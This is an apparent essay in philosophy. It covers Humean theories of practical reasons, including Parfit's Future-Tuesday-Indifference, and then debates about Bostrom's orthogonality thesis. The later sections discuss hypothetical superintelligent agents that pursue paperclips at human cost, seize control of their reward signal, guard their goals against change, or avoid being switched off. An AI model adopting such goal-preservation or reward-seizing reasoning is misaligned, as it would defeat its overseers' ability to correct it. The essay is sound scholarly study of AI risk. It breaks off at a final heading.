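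On the simplest internal theory, a person has a reason to do whatever will serve one of his desires. Williams thinks this is too crude. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but it would be odd to say that he does. So Williams holds that a desire gives no reason for an act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person wrongly believes that the act would satisfy it. These exceptions match the two cases in which Hume allowed us to call a passion unreasonable. If the man drinks the petrol, his desire and his belief still explain why, and he acts rationally given his mistake.

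Williams calls everything that can motivate a person his "subjective motivational set", or S. Besides ordinary desires, S includes loyalties, long-term projects, patterns of emotional reaction and habits of evaluating things, and it needn't be selfish. Williams also counts more than finding means to ends as deliberation. A person might fit two aims together by pursuing one after the other, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to him, or work out what would make for an entertaining evening. He might also imagine in more detail what he has been hoping for and find that he no longer wants it. So deliberation can change S, and an imaginative person may come to want quite new things. Williams requires only that deliberation start from something already in S.

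Suppose a man needs medicine but has no interest in his health, has no false beliefs about it, and could not come to care about it by deliberating from his existing motivations. Williams accepts the uncomfortable result that this man has no reason, in the internal sense, to take the medicine. But he adds that we are seldom sure anyone is like this. When we tell a real patient that he has a reason to take his medicine, we usually think he must want to be well at some level.

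On Williams's view, a man who is consistently indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays already has a reason to avoid that pain if thinking vividly about it would make him start to care. But Parfit's example works only if the man's indifference would survive clear thinking, and in that case Williams has to say that the man has no reason to care.

Williams's main argument is about explanation. If something is a reason, somebody could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did. Suppose Owen does enlist. The fact that there was a reason for him to enlist can't explain this by itself, since it was supposedly just as true when he had no intention of going. His coming to believe that there was a reason might explain why he enlisted. But a man who believes that family honour is a reason to enlist is already disposed to act on it, so he now has an internal reason.

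Anyone who believes in external reasons therefore has to explain how Owen could reach this belief, and the motive that goes with it, by deliberating correctly and not just by being carried away by his family's stirring speeches. He also has to do so without a motive to start from, because if he had one, the reason would have been internal all along. Williams sees no way of meeting both conditions.

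Williams thinks we can still criticize people who lack good motives. We can call them cruel, selfish or imprudent, and we can say that things would be better if they changed. But he thinks it is "bluff" to set aside everything a person cares about and still call him irrational. He says that "the trouble with the egoistic person is not characteristically irrationality."

### Korsgaard's reply

Korsgaard agrees that reasons have to be able to motivate people, but in her paper on scepticism about practical reason, which Russell discusses, she specifies that they "must be capable of motivating rational persons". Rage, grief and illness can prevent a person from acting on a reason. Korsgaard thinks this can happen even with the simplest reasons, when someone sees an easy way to get what she wants and isn't moved to take it, which she calls "true irrationality". We can even imagine a creature that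 was excellent at working out causes and effects but was never moved by its conclusions. So a consideration that doesn't move someone may still be a reason for her.

Korsgaard replies that Williams assumes too much about S. Suppose reason includes a principle that equal pains matter equally, whenever they occur. Then the S of every rational being may include a capacity to be moved by that principle, and the steady man could deliberate from it to caring about pain on Tuesdays. If he doesn't, something is interfering with his rationality. Williams can rule this out only if he already knows that reason has no such principles. Korsgaard makes the same kind of objection to Hume.

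Williams had considered the similar idea that a rational person is disposed to do whatever he believes there is reason to do. He answered that this only postpones the problem, because we still don't know what the person believes when he believes there is a reason. This answer has less force against Korsgaard, because the steady man would be responding to a particular principle about pain rather than to the thought that there is some unspecified reason.

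Russell objects that Korsgaard hasn't explained how a principle of reason could move anyone. Korsgaard compares acting on a good reason with accepting the conclusion of a sound argument, which a rational person does without anyone asking for a special psychological mechanism to explain why. Russell replies that acting on a reason, unlike accepting a conclusion, involves moving something and changing the world. Korsgaard explains why people fail to act on their reasons, citing causes such as grief, but when they succeed she says only that they are rational. A Humean can at least point to a desire. Russell is right that Korsgaard's account lacks an explanation here, but that doesn't show that principles of reason never move people.

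Korsgaard's point about rational persons is also a problem for the familiar argument that only Humean theories of reasons connect reasons with motivation. As Hubin (1999) concedes in *What's Special About Humeanism*, nobody is always moved by her reasons, so Humeans can claim at most that people are moved by their reasons insofar as they are rational, which every theory of reasons can claim. For example, a philosopher who thought that our reasons depend on what everyone would approve of from some imaginary standpoint could add that rational people are moved by those reasons.

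Hubin answers by dividing the Humean theory of reasons into two parts. The first is that a reason for an end is also a reason for the means to it. The second is that all reasons come ultimately from what the person wants or cares about. He thinks the first part is almost beyond dispute, even in hard cases. Suppose you are dying of thirst in the desert, and the Devil offers you a cold ale in return for your child's soul. You seem to have no reason at all to accept, although accepting would get you a drink. Hubin replies that you may have a slight reason, which your other reasons far outweigh. Alternatively, you may never have had a reason to get ale at that price, because you wanted ale obtained in some more ordinary way.

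If everyone can accept the first part, Humeans can say what their rivals can't, that every reason starts from a state that by its nature tends to move people. This makes motivation easier to explain, but it doesn't prove that there are no other reasons, so Korsgaard's reply to Williams still stands. However, she and her allies have to identify the principle that the steady man breaks and show that it is a principle of reason.

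### Street's consistent eccentrics

Sharon Street thinks there is no such principle. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains her general view, which starts from what she calls the practical point of view. Any creature has one if it takes some things to be good or bad, or worth doing or not. Street holds that the only truths about a creature's reasons are those that follow from its own point of view.

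People can still be wrong about their reasons. If a woman judges that she must get to Rome immediately, and only a plane will get her there in time, she has a reason to fly even if she hasn't realized it. She might also judge that she should eat a bowl of chili that contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Her judgment that she should live a long and healthy life takes priority because it fits with far more of the other things she cares about. But only her own judgments, together with the facts, can show that she is wrong. Someone who started with very different concerns, and made no mistakes, would have very different reasons.

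Critics often object to views like this by inventing people who are consistent but very odd. John Rawls imagined a man whose life is organized around counting blades of grass, and Anscombe imagined someone who wants a saucer of mud for no further reason. Several philosophers, including Allan Gibbard (1999), appeal to an ideally coherent Caligula who thinks he has reason to torture people for fun. The subtitle of Street's 2009 defence of Future-Tuesday-Indifference refers to such people as "ideally coherent eccentrics".

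Sharon Street thinks Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays seems irrational partly because Parfit tells us so little about him. She imagines a version of the man whose indifference continues when Tuesday comes. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, she calls him Indy and supposes that a bizarre course of evolution has given him a psychological cycle in which he feels detached from pain on Tuesdays. On those days he notices pain but remains calm, as a Buddhist monk might while enduring hot coals. So he naturally doesn't worry about next Tuesday's pain or regret last Tuesday's.

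Once we know all this, Indy seems strange but not obviously irrational. His history doesn't justify his indifference by any standard outside his own concerns, but on Street's view nobody's basic concerns are justified that way. We care about pain on every day of the week because of the sort of creatures we are, and Indy is a different sort of creature.

This method works less well for Caligula. Indy's indifference harms no one else, and we come to tolerate it once we understand it. We might also come to understand a coherent Caligula, perhaps as something so unlike a human being that the emperor's name is misleading, but he would be no less horrifying. Street can say that any actual torturer probably cares about something that his cruelty damages, such as his friendships or his good opinion of himself, and so may have reasons to stop. But the Caligula in the example cares about nothing of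 the kind, so Street's view implies that he has reason to torture people.

### Agony on a Tuesday that seems like Wednesday

In his reply to Street, Chappell argues that Indy is not a real example of someone indifferent to his suffering on Tuesdays. If Indy feels calm and detached on Tuesdays, he may not really be suffering then. In that case he cares about suffering in the ordinary way, but does not suffer on Tuesdays.

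Chappell imagines Indy in a dungeon with no way to tell the time. One day he notices that he no longer minds the pain he is in, and infers that it must be Tuesday. So his detachment doesn't depend on his beliefs about the date. Parfit's man is supposed to be different, because he is indifferent to pain on a Tuesday as such. Chappell therefore asks us to imagine someone whose psychology is the same throughout the week and whose preferences refer explicitly to Tuesdays. If this man wrongly believed on a Tuesday that it was some other day, his pain would feel as agonizing as ever.

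Chappell tests which kind of man Indy is by offering him a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience.

1. On Tuesday, the machine will give him the complete experience of intense suffering. It may also make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
2. On Wednesday, the machine will give him moderate suffering.

If Indy chose the second session, that would be sane, but it would show that he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. He has just been able to avoid it until now. If he chose the first session because it is on a Tuesday, he would have the preference that Parfit described, but we could no longer excuse him by saying that he doesn't really suffer. Chappell concludes that real Future-Tuesday-Indifference seems as irrational as ever.

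### Answers open to Street

Street could let Indy choose the second session, since Indy would still be consistent and Street thinks that consistent people make no mistake about what matters. But Indy would then be much less eccentric than Parfit's man, and Street would need a new defence of Parfit's man.

A bolder response is to defend the man who chooses the first session. People often care about facts as well as about how their lives feel. A mother might prefer falsely believing for a year that her child had died to having the child die without her ever finding out. She would suffer far more if she got what she preferred, but nobody would call her irrational. The man in the machine also accepts great suffering for the sake of a fact, and he too will suffer only because he has a false belief. When he learns afterwards that it was Tuesday, he will be content with his choice.

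Parfit would reply that a child's life matters and the day of the week doesn't. Nearly everyone would agree, but Street could say that their agreement only reflects what they care about. To show that the man is making a mistake, Parfit needs the day to be unimportant whatever the man cares about, and Street denies that anything is important or unimportant in that sense. So Chappell's offer doesn't refute her, but it does take away the sympathetic picture of a calm man on hot coals, which was her best means of persuading people who start out agreeing with Parfit.

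She could also ask for more details. One reader of Chappell's post agreed that the new version of the man seems irrational, but pointed out that we fill in many things the story leaves open, and that we might have to reject some of them after careful thought. It isn't easy to imagine how someone who feels pain exactly as we do could come to care so much about the calendar.

Other Humeans can criticise the man's choice using Sobel's Reasons Transfer Principle, since he will want the pain to stop once he is in the machine. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, counts Street among those who think that only present concerns give us reasons, so Street can't give this answer.

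Shemmer also rejects the principle, and isn't persuaded by Sobel's point that the sufferer and the chooser are the same person. Your birthday in ten years will be yours too, but that is no reason to celebrate it today. If you expect to lose all your intellectual interests one day and devote yourself to getting rich, it doesn't follow that you must start working towards that now. Shemmer does think future reasons sometimes count in the present, because people often misjudge what they already care about. A young hiker who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff may say he doesn't care whether he ends up in a wheelchair. He may be wrong, and it may be sensible for him to adopt a policy of being careful. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the man in the machine, because he knows exactly what he cares about.

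### The price of each view

Street's supporters have to accept that reason can't fault a coherent torturer, and that a person may have no reason to save a drowning child, even if he would lose nothing by it, if nothing in his point of view favours it. They can still call both people monstrous, as Williams would, and try to stop them, but they can't say that either has overlooked something. The loss isn't mainly practical, since a real Caligula would be unlikely to give up torture because of a good argument. But many people don't only disapprove of him; they also think he is wrong about what he has reason to do. Street has since looked for another way to connect people's reasons with the good of others. The Bates Student's *Street Explains the Difference Between “Me” and “Not Me”* describes a later talk in which she drew on meditative traditions that regard the separation between oneself and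 other people as thin.

A view that ties reasons to consistency can also imply that people who are merely confused have too few reasons. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone at a café who judges that she ought, all things considered, to have the soup, and also that she ought, all things considered, to have the salad, although she knows she can't have both. Street holds that judgments that conflict this directly aren't genuine judgments, so they create no reasons. Neither judgment is deeper than the other, so she can't settle the matter by following the deeper one. She then seems to have no reason to choose either lunch, although both are cheap and nourishing, while the coherent Caligula has plenty of reasons.

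Shemmer (2013), in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, thinks Humeans must also accept that if a desire gives you a reason to act, it gives you a reason to keep the desire. Dancy and Parfit both argue that a desire can't give us a reason to act if we have no reason to keep the desire. Suppose that wanting to play chess gives you a reason to play, but you have no reason to go on wanting to. Then it wouldn't be irrational to get rid of the desire, and with it the reason to play. But we can't rationally wish a reason away. Dancy and Parfit conclude that desires don't give reasons. Shemmer agrees that the two kinds of reason go together, but concludes instead that desires can give both.

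This seems harmless for chess, but if Shemmer is right, a coherent Caligula has a reason to refuse a treatment that would make him kind. Shemmer thinks that only well-informed desires that a person endorses give reasons. This excludes passing impulses but not Caligula's desires, because he has thought about them carefully and approves of them.

Those who side with Parfit avoid all this, but they have to explain how we know which basic preferences are irrational. We can't know this by finding an inconsistency, and they can't rely on agreement among careful thinkers alone, as Smith discovered with Shinger and Shcanlon. They mostly rely on intuitions about cases, and people's intuitions differ. Rawls saw nothing irrational in the life of the man who counts blades of grass, and Lenman isn't troubled by the saucer of mud.

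Shemmer gives a reason to distrust the intuition that nobody could have a reason to want future pain. Most of us have a settled policy of not acting on passing desires that will cause us discomfort later, so a desire for future pain would give us no reason to pursue pain. Our intuitions come from our own limited experience, so we find it hard to believe that things could be different for anyone else. This explains how Parfit could have the intuition even if it were false, but it doesn't show that it is false. The same doubt applies to people who find Indy reasonable, since nobody has ever met anyone like him.

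Parfit can appeal to ordinary cases, such as his example of remembering a burn. Street can agree that you have a reason to avoid being burnt again, because you care about not being burnt. They disagree only about whether you would still have that reason if you didn't care and never would, however clearly you thought about it. Ordinary cases can't settle that, because the people in them do care.

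## Why the orthogonality thesis is said to need neither Humean view

Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on either Humean view. He thinks an extremely intelligent agent could have almost any final goal even if a belief can motivate someone by itself and a consistent preference can be irrational. This matters because philosophers still disagree about both claims, and the thesis would be as doubtful as the Humean views if it depended on them.

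### From intelligence to morality

Bostrom has to answer the argument that enough intelligence would make an agent moral, or at least rule out goals like turning everything into paperclips. John Danaher reconstructs it premise by premise in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Here is his version, with one implicit assumption spelled out.

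1. A sufficiently intelligent agent will come to have certain beliefs, such as the belief that suffering is bad.
2. Anyone with these beliefs is necessarily motivated to act on them.
3. This motivation prevails over whatever else the agent wants.
4. So there are final goals that a sufficiently intelligent agent can't have.

The argument still has supporters. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), if there are objective moral truths, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt them whether or not its designers want it to.

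The Humean theory of motivation would block step 2. If belief alone never motivates anyone, a machine could believe that suffering is bad and carry on making paperclips. But this requires a version of the theory on which beliefs can't produce new desires either, and which holds for every kind of mind. None of the three philosophers Bostrom cites quite provides one. Smith's version lets beliefs produce desires, and Sinhababu's covers only human beings. Lewis's proof doesn't rule out Desire by Necessity, the view that rational agents with the same credences must want the same things, which conflicts sharply with the orthogonality thesis.

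A theory about human beings gives little support to a claim about all possible minds. Bostrom warns against generalising from human minds, which he pictures as a small cluster in a vast space of possible minds, with even Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill close together. Still, if Sinhababu is right about us, there is at least one kind of mind in which moral beliefs don't motivate by themselves, so step 2 can't be true of every mind. Someone who accepts the argument could reply that moral beliefs do motivate by themselves in minds far more intelligent than ours, and evidence about how people feel when they deliberate wouldn't show otherwise.

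Bostrom offers three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false. Since the thesis is only that certain agents are possible, he needs just one of these ways to work, and only for some possible agents.

### Desires strong enough to override

Suppose that a machine comes to believe that suffering is bad, and that this belief makes it want to prevent suffering. It may still want something else more. If it wanted steel more, for example, it would tear down a hospital to get it, though reluctantly. Bostrom says that an agent, however intelligent, could pursue any course of action if it "happens to have certain standing desires of some sufficient, overriding strength", which contradicts step 3.

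Danaher doubts this because he thinks that if moral beliefs motivate at all, they probably motivate very strongly, since a moral belief gives a person a decisive reason to act. But a decisive normative reason needn't be a strong motive. Smith's moral internalism implies only that moral beliefs motivate to some degree, other things being equal. Step 3 needs a much stronger internalism, on which moral beliefs override competing motives in every possible mind.

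Another critic, a participant in *Superintelligence 9*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which restates the thesis, argues that Bostrom has hardly moved away from the Humean theory. The participant argues that we can measure the strength of a motive only against other motives, so saying that desires could override motivating beliefs amounts to saying that beliefs motivate only weakly. The Humean theory is then close enough to the truth that the difference doesn't matter. The participant thinks the theory is correct anyway and sees no reason to avoid relying on it.

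This confuses a claim about one agent with a claim about all agents. Bostrom needs only the possibility of an agent whose desires outweigh its moral beliefs. May could accept that such an agent is possible and still think that moral beliefs often move people strongly, as he thinks Roberta's did.

Bostrom, however, assumes that motives compete by strength, which McDowell denies. On McDowell's view, the danger a courageous soldier faces is not outweighed but silenced, meaning that it does not count as a reason to leave. If a clear view of suffering silenced the attraction of paperclips in the same way, strengthening the desire for paperclips would not make an agent act on it. McDowell would probably say that a machine that kept making paperclips had a clouded view and did not really grasp that suffering is bad. The thesis would then depend on intelligent agents being able to lack this kind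 of understanding, which is Bostrom's second suggestion.

This way of saving the thesis also has a small drawback. A machine that wants paperclips enormously and wants very slightly to prevent suffering has two final goals, whereas Bostrom imagines machines with a "sole fundamental goal". When two plans would yield exactly the same number of paperclips, it would choose the kinder one. The "more or less" in the thesis can probably cover this, and the machine would still harm people to make more paperclips.

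A more serious question is whether the strong desire would last. A man who craves a drug more than anything else might not still crave it if a treatment made him vastly more intelligent. Later in his paper, Bostrom argues that agents usually have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals, because keeping them makes them more likely to be achieved. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, gives the example of someone whose goal is that his football team win. If he stopped having that goal, he might join the other side, which would be bad for the goal. Dung concludes that a superintelligent system would usually keep a harmful goal, whatever its capacity for moral judgement.

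Bostrom allows exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or drop part of a complicated goal that takes too much memory to store. The larger gap is that Dung's argument is about goals an agent might choose to change. On Darwall's account, Roberta comes to care about the textile workers from seeing a film, without choosing to. An agent could protect its goals from this sort of change only if it saw the change coming and knew how to prevent it.

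### Intelligence without the motivating beliefs

Bostrom's second suggestion denies step 1. Perhaps some beliefs motivate everyone who has them, but an agent could become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring them.

In 2012 Danaher found it odd that Bostrom thought an intelligent machine could lack true beliefs, since he took having more accurate beliefs to be part of what it means to be more intelligent. He is more sympathetic in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), where he compares Bostrom's view with an argument by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. Natural selection favours whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce, and Plantinga argues that this need not include true beliefs. Many philosophers reject Plantinga's conclusion, and Danaher adds that engineers would presumably try to build machines that believe truths. But Bostrom needs to claim only that an intelligent machine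 could lack true beliefs in some areas, not all, which Danaher thinks is harder to refute.

A paperclip maximiser would need true beliefs about steel and electricity. It would also need to understand people, since they might switch it off, so it would have to know that they think cruelty is wrong and what they tend to do about it. It isn't obvious that it would have to think cruelty is wrong itself. A historian can work out how a seventeenth-century judge would have treated a suspected witch without believing in witches. So it seems plausible that the maximiser could do without moral beliefs, although a mind that could follow every argument in moral philosophy might find some of them convincing.

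### Systems with no beliefs or desires

Third, Bostrom suggests that someone might build a highly intelligent system with nothing much like human beliefs and desires. He calls it, more neutrally, an "optimization process". Steps 1 and 2 are both about beliefs, so neither would apply to it.

Danaher calls this weak argumentation. Bostrom adds that the suggestion works if people could build such a system to pursue any given final goal, which is little more than the orthogonality thesis again. Danaher also finds it hard to imagine an AI without even rough equivalents of beliefs and desires, partly because it is so unclear what would count as one.

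Whether a system has desires depends on the theory of desire. A system that found ways to make paperclips in many different circumstances would come very close to having a desire in Smith's sense, whatever was going on inside it, but it might have none in Sinhababu's. Lacking desires doesn't help Bostrom here, because the argument from intelligence to morality works through beliefs. A system that predicts the results of its actions already has something that functions as beliefs about steel, so it escapes the argument only if it has nothing that functions as a belief that suffering is bad. The third suggestion therefore adds little to the second, that an intelligent agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs.

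### Intelligence without rationality

Bostrom deals with the Humean view of rationality separately. Suppose Parfit is right that Future-Tuesday-Indifference is irrational. If great intelligence made an agent fully rational, no highly intelligent agent could have this preference or, presumably, want only paperclips.

Bostrom replies that his thesis is about intelligence, not rationality, so the man could plan superbly even if he lacked some sensitivity to "objective reason". This fits Parfit's own distinction between deliberating well and wanting what one has reason to want, so Parfit's followers can accept the reply. Bostrom chooses intelligence, the narrower concept, because he wants to know what different systems would do. Being irrational by Parfit's standards would not make a machine less powerful, and philosophers could be right to criticise it without having any effect on it.

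Bostrom argues similarly about morality. Suppose there are objective moral facts, that any fully rational agent would comprehend them, and that nobody can fully comprehend them without being moved to act accordingly. He says the orthogonality thesis could still be true if an agent could have "impeccable instrumental rationality" but lack some faculty that full comprehension requires. He is again denying step 1, but here he explains why the beliefs might be missing.

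Danaher accuses Bostrom of playing "a dubious definitional game" with Parfit's example. He thinks that if Future-Tuesday-Indifference is irrational, this is because a highly skilled planner couldn't sustain it. He doesn't claim to know this, and says nobody will know whether a superintelligent agent could have the preference until somebody builds such an agent.

He has a point about the man Bostrom describes. In the passage Bostrom quotes from Parfit, the man cares about his pain in the normal way throughout every Tuesday. This makes him the switching man, whom a trader could exploit, and so a strange choice as an example of impeccable planning.

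But greater skill wouldn't obviously make him care about future Tuesdays. A good planner who aimed to suffer as little as possible over his whole life would want to be rid of the indifference, but this man doesn't have that aim. On Monday he wants his arrangements for Tuesday to stand, and Bostrom's argument about keeping one's goals suggests that a clever planner in his position would try to make sure that he still didn't care when Tuesday came. If he succeeded for good, he would become the steady man, whom Bostrom could have used as his example instead.

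### The four combinations

Someone can hold either Humean view without the other, so there are four combinations. In the table, the Humean theory of motivation counts as true only if it is strong enough to block step 2, which means that no belief in any possible mind motivates without the help of an earlier desire.

| Humean theory of motivation | Humean view of rationality | What the orthogonality thesis then rests on |
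|---|---|---|
| True | True | Skill at planning can serve almost any goal |
| True | False | The same, and a superb planner can have an irrational goal |
| False | True | The same as in the first row, and some intelligent agents have overriding desires, never acquire the motivating beliefs, or have nothing like beliefs |
| False | False | All of these assumptions together |

No row contradicts the thesis, so Bostrom is right that it doesn't presuppose either Humean view. But the thesis rests on more assumptions in the lower rows, and his replies are mostly conditional, saying that it could be true if agents of a certain sort are possible. His paper gives someone who thinks such agents are impossible little reason to change their mind.

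### Truths that exclude some minds

The last row is the most demanding case. If moral truths exist and decisively motivate anyone who fully grasps them, then no mind can both fully grasp them and want paperclips above all else. Bostrom can still hold that a paperclip maximiser could have almost any level of intelligence, but it could not fully grasp those truths.

The blind spot might matter for some goals. An agent whose final goal was to write the best possible account of ethics could hardly excel at it without understanding ethics. An agent whose goal involved outwitting people might need to know their moral views, since these affect what they do, but it could learn about them without understanding ethics, just as a colour-blind man can learn which fruit other people call red and predict which they will pick.

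Bostrom adds that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain", so a very intelligent agent could still have gaps in its rationality. But this doesn't cover an agent with no gaps, which "more or less any level of intelligence" might seem to include. If a full grasp of morality ever helped an agent to get what it wanted, the most capable agents would have it, and on the present assumption they would be good.

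Danaher raises a similar worry about the exceptions that Bostrom allows. If very simple minds can't have some goals, very intelligent minds may be unable to have others, and Danaher thinks this is what philosophers like Parfit are claiming.

In 2012 Bostrom called such constraints "weak", but in his 2014 book he left the word out and said only that "some qualifications could be added". *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) goes further and argues that, strictly speaking, these qualifications defeat the thesis, because countless goals are too complex for countless minds and countless others would undermine themselves over time. The post keeps a more modest claim, that final goals can vary far more among intelligent beings than we would guess from knowing humans and other animals. The least intelligent minds hardly matter for Bostrom's purposes, since he is worried about minds more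 intelligent than ours.

### Whether the definition settles the question

Critics also say that Bostrom assumes what he needs to prove. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), frightening scenarios about AI assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Classical decision theory, it says, builds in the same assumption by representing an agent's knowledge and preferences as independent variables. One could go further and say that if "intelligence" just means whatever produces beliefs and plans but never goals, then it is true by definition that intelligence never produces goals.

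Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, which leaves open what else comes with that skill. We could define a good swimmer as someone who swims fast, without mentioning lungs, but it wouldn't follow that someone without lungs could be a good swimmer. Similarly, skill at prediction and planning might require certain goals or produce them, so the definition gives no reason to believe the orthogonality thesis. Danaher notes that Bostrom offers no formal argument that intelligence and final goals are independent, and instead defends the claim against objections.

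### Armstrong's argument from possible machines

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to give a direct argument for the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He leaves aside the debate about moral realism because philosophers can't currently settle it by evidence, and he takes his own question, what motives a machine could have, to be mainly empirical. In an online draft, he says the paper will have succeeded if it forces people who expect intelligent machines to be moral to give positive arguments for this instead of treating it as the default.

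Armstrong begins with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI receives observations and a reward signal. It considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and uses them to predict what would follow from each possible action. Then it takes the action with the highest expected reward. According to Armstrong, no other agent of this kind does better by more than a finite constant. We can link the reward to any goal we can measure, such as the number of paperclips or the number of hungry people who have had a meal, without changing the method of prediction.

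Nobody could build AIXI because no computer could carry out its calculations. Armstrong therefore imagines asking something like AIXI to design a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve its goal there. Because it is so intelligent, it would design the most effective machine possible. He argues that AIXI's impossibility doesn't matter, because if it would succeed in the thought experiment, the machine it designs is possible.

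Someone who denies that an efficient real-world agent could have some goal G must therefore accept several surprising claims. For example:

- A being with unlimited intelligence, time and resources that had goal G would fail if it tried to design such an agent.
- A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and a full knowledge of AI.
- No training by reward and no evolutionary pressure could ever produce such an agent.
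- A rich and highly motivated society couldn't achieve G itself.

Armstrong thinks the last of these goes against everything we know about human nature. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Orthogonality Thesis*. If aliens offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. Yudkowsky uses this to support a strong form of the thesis, on which an intelligent agent that pursues a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal.

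These examples show that people can plan skilfully for a pointless end. But the people in them want the money or, in a version by Armstrong, to avoid destruction, and paperclips are only a means. An anti-Humean about motivation might say that nobody could understand the world so well and want paperclips for their own sake. Armstrong answers by imagining a single AI with two parts. One wants above all to survive, and the other, which needn't be clever, will erase the first unless it makes progress towards G. From the outside, the whole machine reliably pursues G, which is all Armstrong means by having a goal. He says that an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever its circumstances presumably has ice cream among its goals.

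AIXI is an imperfect example, because every version of it is built to maximize reward, and one that we rewarded for paperclips might do better by seizing control of the reward signal. It also has no beliefs about what is good, only predictions about observations and rewards, so it fits Bostrom's suggestion that an agent could be extremely capable and never acquire the motivating beliefs. Someone like Nagel or McDowell could say that AIXI doesn't act for reasons at all, and that their theories were never meant to cover such systems. This reply would protect their theories but concede the orthogonality thesis, which is about what capable agents might pursue.

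### Why Armstrong reaches only a narrower claim

Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. Like Bostrom, he makes an exception for agents that want to be less intelligent. He adds that an agent couldn't function as an intelligent being if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needed twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. So he excludes unmanageably complex goals and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also gives up Bostrom's claim that intelligence and goals can vary freely, and defends only the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

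An agent that could exist with a particular goal might not keep that goal in every environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) therefore distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The strong version holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal in every environment, while the weak version holds that there is at least one environment where they are compatible. The paper's examples of agents whose surroundings would lead them to change their goals count only against the strong version, and Armstrong's thought experiments support the weak one.

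Armstrong's claim about machines that people might actually build is weaker still. He says only that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on their final goals. He argues that if we could build an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, we could connect it to an AI of human ability with goal G. That AI would ask the oracle what each option would lead to and choose the best one for G. The combined system would be a superintelligence with goal G. So anyone who thinks that superintelligent machines can't have goal G must also think that nobody could build an oracle.

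He also considers the claim that every superintelligent machine people designed would end up with one of a few goals. If that were true, every designer with other aims would fail, even those who knew about the danger and tried hard to prevent it. He quotes a commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The joke works partly because a chess computer understands only chess, whereas people who expect intelligence to bring morality are thinking of a mind that understands nearly everything.

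Armstrong accepts that his arguments make the claim about buildable machines more likely but don't prove it. Real designers will use particular methods and aim at a small range of goals, and the thesis doesn't predict which goals their machines will have. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is similarly cautious, using the thesis to say that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good. Armstrong says the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that they will have to work carefully to give a machine the goals they want.

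## Objections from moral knowledge and the meaning of intelligence

Armstrong set moral realism aside, but some critics think it could be what defeats the orthogonality thesis. The mathematician Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considers an argument from three views:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
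3. Anyone who knows that an act is right is motivated to do it.

If all three are true, a superintelligence would know what is right and be moved to do it, so it would give up on turning everything into paperclips. Danaher's version of the argument started from the claim that an intelligent agent would believe that suffering is bad. In Häggström's version, the agent would believe this because the badness of suffering is a fact and intelligent minds are good at discovering facts.

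Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination of the three views the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. He remarks that if it were true, the universe would have to be a beautifully benign place, in which any matter that became intelligent enough would start striving for the good. But he doesn't dismiss the possibility, and he thinks most of his own defence of Bostrom would fail in that case. The forum post *The domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph of intelligence and goals.

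Even a superintelligence that knew and obeyed the moral truths might not be safe for us. In an example Häggström takes from Bostrom's 2014 book, the moral truth is that we should produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are unlikely to be the most efficient way of doing that, so a machine acting on this truth would turn us into something better at feeling pleasure. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests leaving the Milky Way to us and using the rest of the universe for pleasure.

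### How many philosophers accept the premises

Dung notes that the premises are fairly popular. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 per cent favoured anti-realism. They were more evenly divided on moral internalism, with 41 per cent for it and 45 per cent against. The survey had no question on whether moral truths can be known, but few philosophers working on these questions now deny that they can be.

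If the same people answered both questions, the totals of 65 and 41 per cent imply only that between about 7 and 41 per cent of metaethicists accept both realism and internalism. Multiplying the totals gives about 27 per cent, but that estimate is right only if opinions on the two questions are independent. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to reject internalism, in which case the true figure is below 27 per cent.

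Many of the internalists also hold a version that is too weak for the argument. Some think moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, as Smith does. Others think something else can cancel the motivation. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal or rational in the required sense, or it might have a goal that overrides its moral motives.

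### Experts who don't care

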